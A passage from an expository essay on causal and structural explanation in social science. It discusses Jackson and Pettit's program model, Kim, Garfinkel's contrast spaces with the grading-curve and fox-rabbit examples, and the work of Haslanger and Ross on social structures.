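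Pettit's later condition is a little more lenient, because it requires only that *most* of the possible lower-level properties would produce the effect. If the conductor would have forgiven a cough from one elderly patron in the front row, "somebody coughed" still meets the condition. Whether a property meets it also depends on which alternatives we consider. A cough that nobody on the stage could hear would not have annoyed the conductor, and we presumably shouldn't count it.

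This test separates programming from an older idea of Kim's, *supervenient causation*. As Demeter states Kim's definition, one thing's having a property F is a supervenient cause of another thing's having a property F* if and only if:

- the first thing has a lower-level property G that fixes F;
- the second thing has a lower-level property G* that fixes F*;
- there is an objective causal connection between G and G*.

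In the concert example, Bob's coughing guarantees that somebody coughed, and some state of the conductor's brain guarantees that the conductor is annoyed. Bob's cough led to that brain state, so on Kim's definition "somebody coughed" is a supervenient cause of the annoyance, even if the conductor minds only Bob's coughs. Kim's definition depends only on what actually happened, while Jackson and Pettit's also depends on what would have happened if someone else had coughed.

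Jackson and Pettit's test excludes some artificial properties, as an example that Beebee uses for another purpose shows. Jagbir smiles at Jake, and Jake smiles back. When Jagbir smiles, it is also true that he either smiles or climbs Everest. Jake's smile depends on this, since Jake would not have smiled if Jagbir had done neither. Beebee thinks the dependence is spurious, and the property fails the test, because Jake wouldn't have smiled back if Jagbir had been climbing Everest instead. But the test doesn't exclude every artificial property. "Either somebody coughed or part of the ceiling fell down" passes if the conductor hates interruptions, since either event would have annoyed the conductor.

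Strangely, Kim wrote in 1998 that program explanation "does not substantially differ" from supervenient causation, and according to Demeter, Jackson agreed, treating program explanation as a special version of Kim's model. Jackson may be right if he means that a programming property is a supervenient cause that also meets a further condition. Kim's claim is harder to reconcile with the example of the conductor who minds only Bob.

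Demeter thinks they were both wrong, but for a different reason. Kim's model relates wholes to their parts, so what a person thinks depends only on what is going on inside that person. Jackson and Pettit began with beliefs whose content depends partly on the person's surroundings. In another of Putnam's thought experiments, two people are physically alike, but one lives where the rivers and lakes contain water, and the other where they contain a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. Only the first person's thoughts are about water. Nothing outside the head moves a person's arm towards a glass, so it is puzzling how a belief whose content depends on what is in the lakes could explain the movement. Jackson and Pettit answer that the belief programs for the movement by ensuring that a suitable state of the nervous system is present, and this state moves the arm. Their answer needs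 a supervenience thesis that includes the environment, such as global supervenience, and Demeter argues that this makes the two models incompatible.

This difference between the philosophers matters for social properties, which often depend on surroundings, but it seems to come mostly from Kim's other views. The definition of supervenient causation requires only that lower-level properties fix the higher-level ones, and those lower-level properties could include relations to the environment. Even then, "somebody coughed" would still count as a cause under this definition when only Bob's cough mattered. So asking what would have happened with other realizers probably separates the two models more clearly than comparing their forms of supervenience does.

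Kim also disagreed with Jackson and Pettit about what such explanations are worth. He thought that citing a property with no efficacy could give information about an underlying causal process, but that this did not make the explanation causal in its own right. For Jackson and Pettit, a property that programs for an effect is causally relevant to it. They can agree with Kim that a program explanation requires a process that produces the effect, but they think someone who has the full process explanation still has something to learn.

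### Chances

In Pettit's formulation, a programming property "ensures or at least probabilifies" the presence of lower-level properties that produce the effect, so it doesn't have to guarantee them. In the flask example, the laws of mechanics allow all the fastest molecules in the boiling water to stay away from the glass, but this is so improbable that we can ignore it.

This probabilistic programming is not the same as raising the chance of an effect. Demeter proposes to explain causal relevance in terms of chances, following the philosopher Hugh Mellor. On this view, C is a cause of E if E's chance is greater with C than without it:

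ch<sub>C</sub>(E) > ch<sub>∼C</sub>(E)

Demeter adds that a behavior can have one probability given a mental state and another given the neural state that produces the behavior, because the mental state also depends on the environment. This is supposed to show that the two states are different causes and that neither removes the other's causal power.

However, a property can satisfy the inequality without programming for anything. A habit that raises the chance of a disease from one in a thousand to two in a thousand still doesn't make the disease probable. Conversely, a property can make an effect very probable without raising its chance, if the effect would have been just as probable anyway. The proposal also fits the uranium example badly. Whether some of the uranium's atoms are decaying doesn't depend on the environment, so Demeter's reason for expecting a difference in chances doesn't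 apply. Chance-raising may be a good account of causal relevance, but it differs from Jackson and Pettit's.

### Levels, and what happens if there is no lowest one

Programming can also be indirect. A property may ensure that there is some property at the next level down, which may also only program for the effect. That second property then ensures that there is an efficacious property lower still. For example, the boiling point programs for the impact of some molecule on the glass, but the molecule's momentum may only program for whatever its constituent particles do. Pettit's model allows the efficacious property to be several levels down, and we often don't know how many.

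If only the properties of fundamental physics are strictly efficacious, we almost never give a process explanation. Neither "these atoms decayed" nor "Bob coughed" would count as one. Jackson and Pettit accept that nearly all our explanations are program explanations in this strict sense.

But they also allow a relative use of the distinction, in which we choose a level and treat the properties there as the efficacious ones. As Demeter describes it, we can treat mental properties as efficacious relative to social ones, neurological properties as efficacious relative to mental ones, and so on down. "Bob coughed" gives the process relative to "somebody coughed", but not relative to the movements of Bob's diaphragm. On this use, an individualist who gives people's motives as a process explanation can't claim that motives have an absolute efficacy that social facts lack.

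The relative use becomes more important if there is no lowest level, so that every particle has smaller parts and every property depends on others below it. On the strict use, no property would then be efficacious, because none would produce an effect without depending on another property further down. Strictly, there would be no programming either, since a programming property ensures the presence of a property that produces the effect.

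Demeter thinks program explanation survives this possibility but Kim's model does not, for much the same reason Block gave against the exclusion argument. Demeter also argues that Kim can't stop the analysis at some convenient level, since two things alike at that level might have different realizers further down, and so different causal powers. Kim wrote in one place that a layered picture of the world doesn't need a lowest level, though elsewhere he assumed there was one.

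I doubt that this gives Jackson and Pettit much of an advantage.

It depends on the relative use, and Kim could adopt something similar by treating the causal relations at one level as basic for the purpose of explaining those above. The relative use also creates a problem. Pettit presents the model as an account of how higher-level and lower-level causes are related "in the objective arrangement of things", but which properties count as efficacious now depends partly on the level we choose to start from. He could reply that the choice affects only the labels. Whether most people's coughs would have annoyed the conductor is an objective matter, and the answer is the same whether we describe the coughs in terms of people, muscles or particles.

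## Why structural and individual explanations can both be needed

Jackson and Pettit applied the idea of programming to societies in two 1992 papers, *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* and *Structural Explanation in Social Theory*. They agree with individualists that facts about individuals are more fundamental than social facts, and that whatever produces a rise in crime does so at the level of particular people or lower. But they deny that an explanation always gets better as it moves closer to that level.

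### Two kinds of information

The argument for preferring detail assumed that an explanation of smaller grain contains all the information in one of larger grain. Jackson and Pettit reply that there are two different things to learn about an event's causal history:

- *Contrastive information* marks off the actual course of events from other courses that events might have taken.
- *Comparative information* concerns what the actual course has in common with other possible courses that end in the same way.

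Suppose a walker comes down from a ridge and ends up at the beach. The explanation "She went left at the barn and then followed the stream" is contrastive, because it separates her path from all the others. The explanation "Every path on that side of the ridge leads to the beach" is comparative. Someone who heard only the first explanation might wrongly think she would have missed the beach by turning right at the barn.

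The example for unemployment and crime is a hypothetical town with two large employers, a cannery and a brewery. The cannery closes, 800 people lose their jobs, and burglaries go up. The table compares this with three other ways the year might have gone.

| Course of events | Who loses their job | Unemployment | Burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 800 cannery workers | rises | rise |
| Possible | 800 brewery workers | rises | rise |
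| Possible | 400 workers from each | rises | rise |
| Possible | nobody | stays the same | stay the same |

The individual explanation lists the cannery workers who turned to burglary, with their reasons. It fits only the top row, so it excludes the two other rows in which burglaries rise. The structural explanation, that burglaries rose because unemployment did, fits all of the top three rows. It identifies what they share and adds that this was enough for burglaries to rise.

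Neither the structural explanation nor the individual one contains the other. Nobody could work out from the unemployment figure that the cannery had closed. The list of job losses entails that unemployment rose, but not that burglaries would also have risen if the brewery had closed instead.

A second town could have exactly the same events, person for person, and differ only in that its brewery has promised two years' pay to anyone it lays off. Closing that brewery would therefore not have led to any burglaries. The individual explanation is the same in both towns, but in the second it would be misleading to say that burglaries rose because unemployment rose, since it mattered which workers lost their jobs. Whether the structural explanation is a good one therefore depends partly on what the brewery workers would have done if they had lost their jobs, even though they kept them.

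An individualist could survey the brewery workers too, and might find that they also have no savings and live near the same badly locked warehouses. Anyone with both the survey and the list could then work out that it didn't matter which employer closed. Jackson and Pettit can accept this. The survey supplies comparative information, which they say the list lacks. It doesn't add detail about how the burglaries came about, since the brewery workers had no part in them.

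Which explanation is more useful depends on what someone wants to know. A detective needs the names, while a council deciding whether to lend the brewery money needs to know whether its closure would have the same result. Ross (2023) describes a continuing debate over whether social structure or individual choice deserves priority in explaining health, behavior and economic patterns. If Jackson and Pettit are right, there is no general answer, because structural explanation "gives a different kind of information on the causal history" of an event. They therefore disagree even with individualists who tolerate structural explanations but think the individual explanation is always more interesting.

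They also point out that individualists' own explanations leave out detail. "He broke in because he needed money" omits most of what went on in the burglar's mind, such as the memory that made him think of the warehouse. An individualist who finds this explanation good enough is presumably relying on comparative information about one person, namely that his need would have led him to the same warehouse even through a different train of thought.

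### Free people who make little difference

If high unemployment made a rise in burglaries almost certain, the burglars may seem to have had no choice. Jackson and Pettit think this worry comes from confusing two disputes, which Understanding Society describes.

The dispute between *atomism* and *holism* is about how people depend on one another. Atomists think that a person's ability to form concepts and have thoughts does not logically depend on other people. Holists think that it does, for example because a word or concept has a settled meaning only if other people respond to things in similar ways. (Holism here is a view about thought, not the view that sociologists should explain things by social wholes.)

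Strict *collectivists* hold that people must act as the social structures above them prescribe, while *individualists* hold that people can do otherwise. This dispute is independent of whether all our concepts come from a shared language. In *The Common Mind*, Pettit defends the view that they do, and also that nothing in society dictates what we do.

The program model is supposed to let us accept individualism in this sense and still agree with collectivists that "individuals often make little difference in the course of history". An example shows how both could be true. Suppose each of the 800 people who lost their jobs has a one in ten chance of turning to burglary and decides independently of the others. On average, 80 will become burglars, and the chance of fewer than 50 doing so is well below one in a thousand. Nobody forces any of them to steal, but if one of them resolves never to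 do so, the expected number falls only from 80 to 79.9.

This also clarifies the claim that other people would have turned to crime if these people had not, which could mean at least two things. It could mean that if the same year happened again, a different group of about 80 would probably turn to burglary. The claim is true of the burglars only in this sense, because if all 80 had stayed honest and the other 720 had decided as before, none of the newly unemployed would have committed burglary. In other cases, the claim means that people replace one another. If a dealer will pay for a fixed amount of stolen copper each week, another thief will take whatever the first leaves behind.

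The program model requires only the weaker of these, since a programming property only has to make it very probable that some suitable cause will be present. The difference matters in practice, because locking up the 80 burglars would reduce burglaries in the first case but might do very little in the second.

Structures can also explain what people do by changing what they want. Years of unemployment might make theft seem normal in some neighborhoods, so that people there are no longer very reluctant to steal. Jackson and Pettit call this the "subversive" model of structural explanation, because the structure changes people's psychology without their noticing. This is probably common, and it is a more serious threat to autonomy. The program model doesn't require it, since unemployment could program for burglaries even if everyone in the town had formed their values entirely on their own.

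Daniel Little, who writes Understanding Society, thinks the discussion of autonomy is a distraction. In Little's view, whether people are free and which level explains more are "really quite different questions", and the first isn't very important for a sociologist. The questions do seem different, but many people resist structural explanations because they think accepting one means giving up free choice, so it is worth showing that it doesn't.

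### Why some patterns last

Comparative information can also concern a lasting pattern of behavior. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, tries to solve a puzzle about rational-choice theory, which explains behavior outside the economy by assuming, as economists do, that people are fairly self-interested. In ordinary life people hardly seem to think about their own advantage. They return a phone call because it would be rude not to, and they vote because there is an election. If self-interest had no part in these decisions, it is hard to see how it could explain them.

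Pettit answers that self-interest remains in the background in case it is needed. Most of the time people follow their habits and culture. But when this starts to harm their interests too much, "alarm bells" ring, and they begin to consider what they stand to gain or lose. The bells might ring because the situation is unfamiliar, or because other people in the same position are doing noticeably better.

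Pettit compares this with a ball that rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts without touching them. The posts explain why the ball would have stayed on course if something had knocked it sideways, though not why it started rolling straight or kept doing so. Pettit calls this *resilience*, and treats it as something to explain in addition to how a pattern arose and what keeps it going from day to day.

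One of his examples is slavery in the American South. Suppose that slaveholders thought about slavery mainly in religious terms. Their economic interests could still explain why, up to the Civil War, emancipationists never caused more than a temporary crisis. Any slaveholder who began to have doubts would also have begun to consider what emancipation would cost him.

Explanations of this kind are common in science under another name. R.A. Fisher explained why many species have about as many males as females. Whenever one sex becomes scarce, he argued, parents who produce more of that sex have a reproductive advantage, which brings the numbers back to equality. This explains why the ratio is stable, whatever first produced it.

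Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, objects that in Pettit's own examples self-interest seems to be in control all along. Slaves provided cheap labor, and slaveholders bought them in a market. Pettit thinks golf clubs would survive a rise in fees because members would remember how useful the club is for meeting business contacts, but people who want to play golf often compare fees before they join. Hindriks also argues that rules and self-interest often motivate people together, so we shouldn't use rules to explain ordinary behavior and self-interest only to explain emergencies. Tieffenbach (2016) finds standby self-interest a helpful addition to invisible-hand explanations, but doubts that it reconciles the economist's picture of the mind with the everyday one.

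These criticisms apply more to the examples than to the idea of resilience. Pettit calls it "unlikely" that self-interest never has any actual influence, and assumes this only to show that self-interest could explain something even then. If self-interest did affect slaveholders every day, we can still ask how much pressure slavery could have withstood, and we may not be able to answer that from their everyday motives.

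Resilience doesn't have to come from self-interest. In one of Pettit's cases, a government reduces the penalties for a type of crime because criminologists have persuaded it that harsh penalties do more harm than good. Sooner or later somebody commits an outrageous crime of that type. The media report it, the public is furious, and politicians who want to keep their seats have to respond in a sentence or two on television. The only response that fits is a promise of harsher penalties, so the old penalties return. The politicians may be acting out of self-interest, but the public's anger is not self-interested.

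Resilience is different from programming. The rise in unemployment consisted of the job losses that led to the burglaries, whereas neither the posts nor anything they are made of touched the ball. The posts therefore don't program for the ball's actual path, and explain only why that path was secure. Individualists could use this distinction to reply that the burglars' motives explain why burglaries rose, while high unemployment explains the separate fact that burglaries would have risen anyway. The two explanations would then be compatible, but only because they explain different things, which is less than ecumenists want. On Jackson and Pettit's view, the comparative information is about the causal history of the rise itself, and so belongs to its explanation.

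### Is "somebody" a social structure?

An individualist could make two further objections, which are harder to answer. The first is that "some individual" is not at a higher level than "this individual". In the concert example, "somebody coughed" is less specific than "Bob coughed", but both are about members of the audience. Similarly, "some people or other turned to burglary" is still about people. If this is right, Jackson and Pettit have shown that it can be worth leaving out details about individuals, but not that we need explanations in terms of social structures.

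The other objection is that individualists don't explain by naming people. An economist who explains a shortage of apartments by a cap on rents will say that landlords offer fewer apartments when they have to charge less, without mentioning any particular landlord. This explains the shortage by a type of person in a type of situation, and it already carries comparative information because it implies that other landlords would have done the same. If so, the list of named burglars represents a kind of individualism that hardly anyone practices.

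In fairness to Jackson and Pettit, Elster and Taylor did write that explanations should be as detailed as possible, which, taken literally, leads to a list of names. Neither objection defeats the reply to the preference for detail, because that reply doesn't depend on which level the details belong to and applies equally to Bob's cough and the unemployment rate.

The case for *structural* explanation holds up less well. One person can't have an unemployment rate, but the rate is close to a headcount, and an individualist can say "when this many people lose their jobs, some of them will steal" without losing much of the explanation. Every course of events in the table that ends in more burglaries also involves someone who has lost a job and needs money, so an individualist can explain them all by citing that type of person.

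The structural explanation would do better if the alternatives had no such type in common. Suppose that burglaries might have risen in any of these ways:

- people who lost their jobs stole because they needed money;
- parents moved away to find work, and their teenage children broke into shops out of boredom;
- so many shops closed that the streets were empty at night, and the town's existing burglars found their work easier.

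High unemployment could ensure that at least one of these would happen. But no single type of person or motive is common to all three, and the burglars in the last case may never have had a job to lose. If unemployment leads to crime this way, explaining the rise only through the type of person who was in fact responsible would miss something. An individualist could still join the three types with "or", as Bradley's reductionist does with sets of job losses, but nothing about the types themselves shows why these three belong on one list.

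Jackson and Pettit's example doesn't establish that much, because it mostly varies which people are unemployed. They need evidence from social science that a structure leads to the same result through different *kinds* of individual behavior. This is plausible for some structures but not others, and philosophers can't settle which by argument.

### Patterns without institutions

Little fairly complains that Jackson and Pettit take nearly all their examples from patterns and correlations. *Structural Explanation in Social Theory* opens with six examples of social facts, including the higher status of the rich, a worldwide fall in the number of smokers and the falling birth rate in Western countries. Only one of the six, the Soviet withdrawal of troops from Afghanistan, is something an organization did, and none is about how an organization works.

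Little thinks the program model suits some social events well enough, such as a race riot in a city with a history of police abuse. Almost any incident might have started the riot, much as almost any spark can start a forest fire after a long drought. But Little thinks the model leaves out structures that have causal powers of their own and act on each other and on people, like those in Kathleen Thelen's studies of institutions.

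The program model can be applied to the failure of Southwest Airlines in December 2022. The airline's software was so inadequate that a breakdown was likely in some busy week, whichever storm or staff shortage set it off. But this explanation treats the software as a standing condition, like the drought, and leaves out why the company still had it. Little's explanation covers that too, by describing the pressure that quarterly revenue reports put on the company's executives.

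Pettit's example of criminal penalties is much closer to what Little wants, since it involves newspapers, elections and a legislature. It is convincing because Pettit describes, step by step, how each responds to the others. If he had said only that something about modern democracies makes harsh penalties hard to remove, we would know that reform was likely to fail but not which part of the system a reformer should try to change.

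## Garfinkel's argument from the question being asked

Eleven years before Jackson and Pettit's papers on social explanation, Alan Garfinkel defended structural explanations in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) by looking at the questions that explanations answer.

Garfinkel begins with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest who visited Sutton in prison asked him why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks are where the money is. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of earning an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, say, grocery stores. His answer was true, and another robber might have found it useful, but it didn't answer the priest's question.

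On Garfinkel's view, every why-question asks why one thing happened *rather than* certain others. The set of alternatives is the question's *contrast space*. The priest was asking why Sutton robbed banks rather than working an honest job, but Sutton took him to be asking why he robbed banks rather than other places. Two explanations compete only if they answer the same question, so "that's where the money is" doesn't compete with "he grew up poor and fell in with thieves".

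Fred Dretske drew attention to such contrasts in 1972, and Bas van Fraassen built them into a general theory of explanation in 1980. Garfinkel used them to argue that some questions about societies have only structural answers.

### One A for fifty students

Garfinkel's best-known example is a class of 50 students. The professor announces that there will be one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary, who wrote an original and thoughtful final exam, gets the A.

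Mary got the A because her final was the best in the class, which is a fact about all fifty finals. If Bob had written a better one, Mary would have got a B for the same work. Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, agrees with Garfinkel that it is inadequate to say Mary got the A because she wrote an original and thoughtful final, though this seems natural. Ten other students may have written such finals too, and got Bs.

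We can count how much the curve rules out. Without it, each student can get any of three grades whatever the others get, so the number of possible outcomes for the class is

3<sup>50</sup> ≈ 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>

With the curve, there are 50 ways to choose the student who gets the A, and then 49!/(24! × 25!) ways to choose which 24 of the remaining 49 get Bs. Everyone else gets a C. The number of possible outcomes is therefore

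50 × 49!/(24! × 25!) ≈ 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup>

Only about one in 227 million of the original outcomes is still possible. Garfinkel calls a restriction like this a *structural condition* on the contrast space.

The curve also makes the grades depend on one another. In the larger space, Mary's A leaves Bob's grade open, so we could explain the whole class's grades by combining fifty separate explanations, one for each student. This doesn't work in the smaller space, because if Mary has the A, Bob can't have one, and the professor can't raise Bob from a C to a B without lowering somebody else.

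Suppose someone asks why there was only one A. The reason is that the professor had decided to give exactly one. "Only Mary wrote a really good final" might be the right answer in an ordinary class, but it is wrong in this one, because there would still have been one A if twenty students had written really good finals, or if none had. The students' work helps to explain who got the A, but facts about individual students, even taken together, make no difference to the number of As.

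This matters for advice, because any one student in Mary's class can improve their chances by working harder, but if they all work harder there will still be only one A. Similarly, suppose a town has 1,000 workers and 900 jobs. Each unemployed person may have fewer qualifications than the people with jobs, and may be someone a training course would get hired. But if the number of jobs stays the same, training everybody changes only which 100 people are unemployed.

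The comparison depends heavily on whether the number of jobs is fixed. A professor can decide to give only one A, but firms might hire more people once more people have the right skills. Economists have to find out how closely a real labor market resembles Mary's class, and in some places the resemblance may be slight.

An individualist could also point out that the curve exists because one individual, the professor, decided on it, and that "Mary wrote the best final" only compares people with other people, which methodological individualists usually allow. This seems right. The example is a problem for anyone who thinks we can explain each person's position by facts about that person alone and then add up the results. Few philosophers would defend that view if it were stated outright, but it is easy to assume when talking about who is poor and who isn't.

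### The fox that caught the rabbit

Garfinkel's other main example comes from ecology. In places where foxes live on rabbits, both populations tend to go up and down in cycles. The standard simple model, named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, has two equations, where R is the number of rabbits and F the number of foxes:

dR/dt = aR − bRF

dF/dt = cRF − mF

Rabbits multiply at the rate a when there are no foxes, and foxes die off at the rate m when there are no rabbits. The two meet at a rate proportional to R times F, and these meetings reduce the number of rabbits and feed the foxes. Many rabbits lead to many foxes, which lead to few rabbits, then few foxes, and so on. The model doesn't represent any particular animal. Each rabbit's daily risk of being eaten is bF, which depends on how many foxes there are but not on which ones.

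Suppose a fox has eaten a particular rabbit. We could explain this by saying that the fox population was high, or that the rabbit passed through this fox's "capture space", the area in which the fox could catch it. A reductionist will say that the capture is what really happened and that the size of the population only summarizes many such events.

Garfinkel replies that the two explanations answer different questions. The rabbit's path explains why *this* fox ate it rather than some other fox. But the path is a poor answer to why the rabbit died rather than survived, because it suggests that the rabbit would have lived if it had gone another way. With so many foxes about, another one would probably have caught it.

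To illustrate how large the difference can be, suppose there are 50 foxes, each with a one in a thousand chance of catching this rabbit on any given day.

| Foxes in the area | Rabbit's chance of surviving two months |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.0% |
| 49 (without the fox that actually caught it) | 5.3% |
| 5 | 74% |

Garfinkel calls this *redundant causality*. Several possible causes would each be enough for the effect, and if one fails to act, another is likely to act instead. This differs from the firing squad, where two bullets actually arrive, because the other foxes did nothing to this rabbit. They would have caught it only if it had escaped the fox that caught it.

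Redundancy makes the explanation by the rabbit's path *unstable*. If the rabbit had run ten meters further to the left, the explanation would no longer apply, although the rabbit would probably still have died within the two months. Garfinkel thinks we usually want explanations that survive such small changes, because we are seldom interested in one event in all its detail. Stable explanations are also useful in practice, because someone who wants to save rabbits needs to know that removing this fox would do almost nothing, while removing most of the foxes would do a lot.

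But stability is only one possible reason for leaving out detail. Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, argues that philosophers only seem to agree that abstract explanations are better, because they have four different kinds of abstractness in mind and different reasons for valuing each. Haslanger, for example, praises structural explanations both for being stable and for applying to many cases, but an explanation can have one of these virtues without the other. If three separate groups of assassins are determined to kill a king, he would almost certainly die even if one group failed, but the explanation covers only one king. Speed and spin explain how any tossed coin lands, but a tiny change in either would reverse the result.

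The answer also depends on a time limit that the question "Why did the rabbit die?" leaves out. On any one day, the 50 foxes together have only about a 5% chance of catching this rabbit. So if we ask why it died on Tuesday rather than living until Wednesday, the best answer is probably that it ran into that particular fox. The fox population is a better answer if we ask why the rabbit didn't last the summer. This supports Garfinkel's general point about questions, but it also means the example shows less than it seems to until someone specifies the contrast.

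The fox and rabbit example also involves little structure. A high fox population is close to a headcount, like an unemployment rate, and each fox could hunt the same way if the others weren't there. In Mary's class, by contrast, the grades depend on one another. The fox example therefore supports the conclusion that a particular cause may matter very little when others would have taken its place, while Mary's class supports a different conclusion, that we can't always explain the members of a group one at a time.

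### What Jackson and Pettit call contrastive

Garfinkel uses contrasts to defend structural explanations, while Jackson and Pettit call the detail in individual explanations "contrastive". These different uses of contrast can make Garfinkel look like their opponent.

But there is no real disagreement. We can imagine a list of every way the rabbit's summer could have gone. The detailed story of its death picks out the actual summer from the list. Garfinkel's question, why the rabbit died rather than survived, divides the list into the summers in which it dies and the summers in which it lives. To answer it, we need to know what the summers in which it dies have in common that the others mostly lack. So explaining one of Garfinkel's broad contrasts requires what Jackson and Pettit call comparative information.

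Garfinkel's argument doesn't depend on their views about causal efficacy, though. Someone who thinks that only the fox's bite caused anything can agree that the bite doesn't explain why the rabbit failed to last the summer, and so can someone who thinks the fox population was a cause in its own right. Kim's principle of explanatory exclusion doesn't apply, because the two explanations answer different questions.

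Garfinkel's two explanations answer different questions, so they don't explain quite the same thing. Jackson and Pettit make the stronger claim that a single thing can have both kinds of explanation. An individualist would still have to admit, on Garfinkel's view, that some good questions about societies have only structural answers.

Garfinkel also doesn't explain why the number of foxes is a correct answer when the number of butterflies isn't, even though both fit the question grammatically. The program model explains this, since a large number of foxes makes it very probable that some fox will catch the rabbit. The two arguments therefore seem to work better together than alone.

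### Rather than what, who or when?

The philosophers Erik Weber and Jeroen Van Bouwel made the idea of a contrast more precise in *Can We Dispense with Structural Explanations of Social Facts?* (2002). They distinguish three types:

- A *P-contrast* is between properties. Why does this object have property P rather than property P′?
- An *O-contrast* is between objects. Why does this object have P while that one has P′?
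- A *T-contrast* is between times. Why does this object have P now when it had P′ before?

*What is social structural explanation?* (Ross 2023) discusses at length an example of Haslanger's that shows how much the type can matter. Jason's factory shift starts at six in the morning, and the first bus of the day takes 45 minutes and gets him there on time. Then the city cancels the route in a round of cutbacks. Jason can't afford any other way to get to work, the manager has no other shift to offer, and Jason loses his job.

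Why did Jason lose his job rather than move to a later shift? The factory had no later shift for him. Why did he lose it when a colleague from the same street (an addition to the example) kept hers? She has a car and he is too poor to buy one. Why did he lose it this month rather than last month? The city cancelled the bus. All three answers are true and concern Jason's circumstances, but different people could have done something about each one: the factory's managers, whoever could have helped Jason get a car, and the city council.

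An O-contrast can just as easily have an individual answer as a structural one. If a second colleague kept his job by sleeping on his brother's sofa near the factory, the difference between him and Jason may be that he asked his brother and Jason never thought to ask anyone.

Weber and Van Bouwel do think that structural explanations are more efficient than individual ones for contrasts between *social* facts. Suppose burglaries rose in one town but not in the next. An individualist could write out the history of every resident of both towns and compare the two sets. It would be much quicker to say that only one town lost its cannery. This is a modest claim, since a slower explanation may still be a good one, and it holds only if the cannery was the relevant difference.

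Unlike Garfinkel, they also allow questions without any contrast, such as why burglaries rose. They think that whether an individual or a structural explanation better answers such a question depends on what the person asking is interested in.

### Positions and the people who occupy them

Haslanger wanted an account of social structures that showed both what they are and how they explain, and she took Garfinkel's example of the class as a starting point. In her own first example, which is simpler, she puts a treat inside a ball and throws it for her dog. The ball goes over a hill and rolls down into a gully.

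It is easier, and in many ways better, to explain why the treat is in the gully by saying that it was in the ball and the ball rolled down the hill than by tracing the treat's path centimeter by centimeter. The treat would have ended up there even if Haslanger had thrown the ball a little higher or the wind had been stronger. If she had thrown a loose handful of treats, being part of the handful would have explained almost nothing about where any one of them landed, because the treats in a handful don't constrain each other. If she had put the treat inside a cube, it probably wouldn't have reached the gully.

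For Haslanger, a structure is a complex thing whose parts constrain one another's behavior. A structure has *positions*, which she also calls nodes, and these are distinct from whoever occupies them. Haslanger takes this distinction from Stewart Shapiro's work on mathematics. In baseball, for example, "the shortstop" can refer to a position that different people fill or to the person playing it today, who may have played second base yesterday.

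Haslanger thinks that when we explain something by a structure, we are explaining what happens at a position in it. It matters that the treat was inside something round, and that Mary was in a class with one A and wrote the best final, but not whether the treat was bacon or beef, or what Mary had for breakfast. We can then ask why this person occupies that position, or we can ask why the structure has such a position at all, for example why the class has a curve, which isn't a question about Mary.

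Ross accepts that structures explain by constraining people but objects to the idea that they explain the way a whole explains its parts. One reason is that Jason is part of many wholes, including his family, his church and the population of the Earth, and none of them explains why he lost his job, so being part of a whole doesn't by itself explain anything. Another is that we normally test whether one thing causes another by changing the first and seeing what happens to the second. We can't do this with the ball and the treat, because moving the ball already moves the treat.

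Haslanger has a fair reply to the objection about testing. We can change the *shape* of the ball, by using a cube, and see where the treat ends up. She would presumably answer the objection about Jason's church by saying that the church doesn't constrain how he gets to work. But both replies rely on the constraint and not on the relation between whole and part, so they bring her view closer to Ross's.

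On Ross's own account, structures and individual choices are both causes, and they interact. A structure is a *causal constraint*, meaning that it limits and guides what other causes can bring about. Ross borrows an example from Dretske, in which a switch is wired to either a light or a bell. Someone flips the switch and the light comes on. If we ask why the light came on just then, the answer is the flip, but if we ask why the light came on rather than the bell, the answer is the wiring. Dretske calls the flip a *triggering* cause and the wiring a *structuring* cause.

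Ross's account allows structure to matter more in some cases than others. Jason wanted to get to work but couldn't without the bus, so the cancelled route explains why he lost his job. If the bus had been running and he had decided to stay in bed, his decision would explain it. Ross hopes this account will justify the claim, common in public health, that structures can be the *main* causes of an outcome.

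This works well at the extremes. It is less clear how it applies to Ross's example of poor neighborhoods where the nearest shop selling fresh vegetables is a three-hour walk away and where fast-food companies aim their advertising. Eating well there is very hard but not always impossible, and a few people may manage it. The shops probably explain most of why people in this neighborhood eat worse than people across town, but they can't explain why one resident eats worse than the neighbor next door, because both have the same shops.

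### Structures that change people's minds, and structures that don't need to

Structures constrain people in at least two ways. *Social structural explanation* calls an explanation *non-autonomous* if a structure has its effect by shaping people's attitudes, and *autonomous* if the structure would have the effect whatever their attitudes were. Non-autonomous explanations correspond to Jackson and Pettit's "subversive" model, and autonomous ones to their program model.

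Residential segregation in the United States could have an autonomous or a non-autonomous explanation. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that living apart leads white people to stigmatize Black people, and that the stigma helps keep the groups apart. This explanation is non-autonomous because it depends on how living apart affects people's minds. The political scientist Jessica Trounstine instead emphasizes land-use rules. Residents of whiter areas support strict rules because they want stable property values and good schools, and the rules make houses there too expensive for many people of color. Residents can end up voting for the same rules whether or not they are racially resentful.

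Another case is Lisa, a feminist who dislikes housework. She leaves her job when she has a child, because childcare is expensive and her husband earns more. A woman who thought mothers belong at home would have made the same choice. So we can't infer how many women believe in traditional roles from the number who leave their jobs.

The two kinds of explanation suggest different remedies. If segregation persists because of stigma, bringing people together might reduce it. If it persists because of zoning, changing everyone's beliefs about race might do little as long as homeowners still gain from the rules.

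Calling these explanations "autonomous" exaggerates slightly. Lisa's choice doesn't depend on her views about gender, but she does have to care about her family's income, and Trounstine's residents have to care about their property values. The explanations hold across a wide range of attitudes, but not all. They may also leave room for explanations that cite attitudes, which can answer a different question. Lisa rather than her husband stayed at home because he earned more, but what people believe about men, women and work may partly explain why husbands earn more in so many families.

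The non-autonomous kind has problems too. A norm or an ideology exists at least partly in people's heads, so it can be hard to say where the structure stops and the psychology starts. Influence also runs in both directions, since what people want affects what they notice about their surroundings. And "capitalism" is too general a term to identify what could change a particular person's mind. The explanation has to identify something more specific, such as a bonus scheme or an advertisement.

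### Does the person asking decide what explains?

If every explanation depends on a contrast, and we choose the contrast, then we may also seem to choose whether structures explain anything. One politician asks why Smith is unemployed rather than Jones, and is told that Smith is poorly qualified. Another asks why 100 people are unemployed rather than none, and is told that there is a shortage of jobs. Each gets a satisfactory answer, so a critic could say that Garfinkel has turned a disagreement about the world into a difference in which questions people happen to ask.

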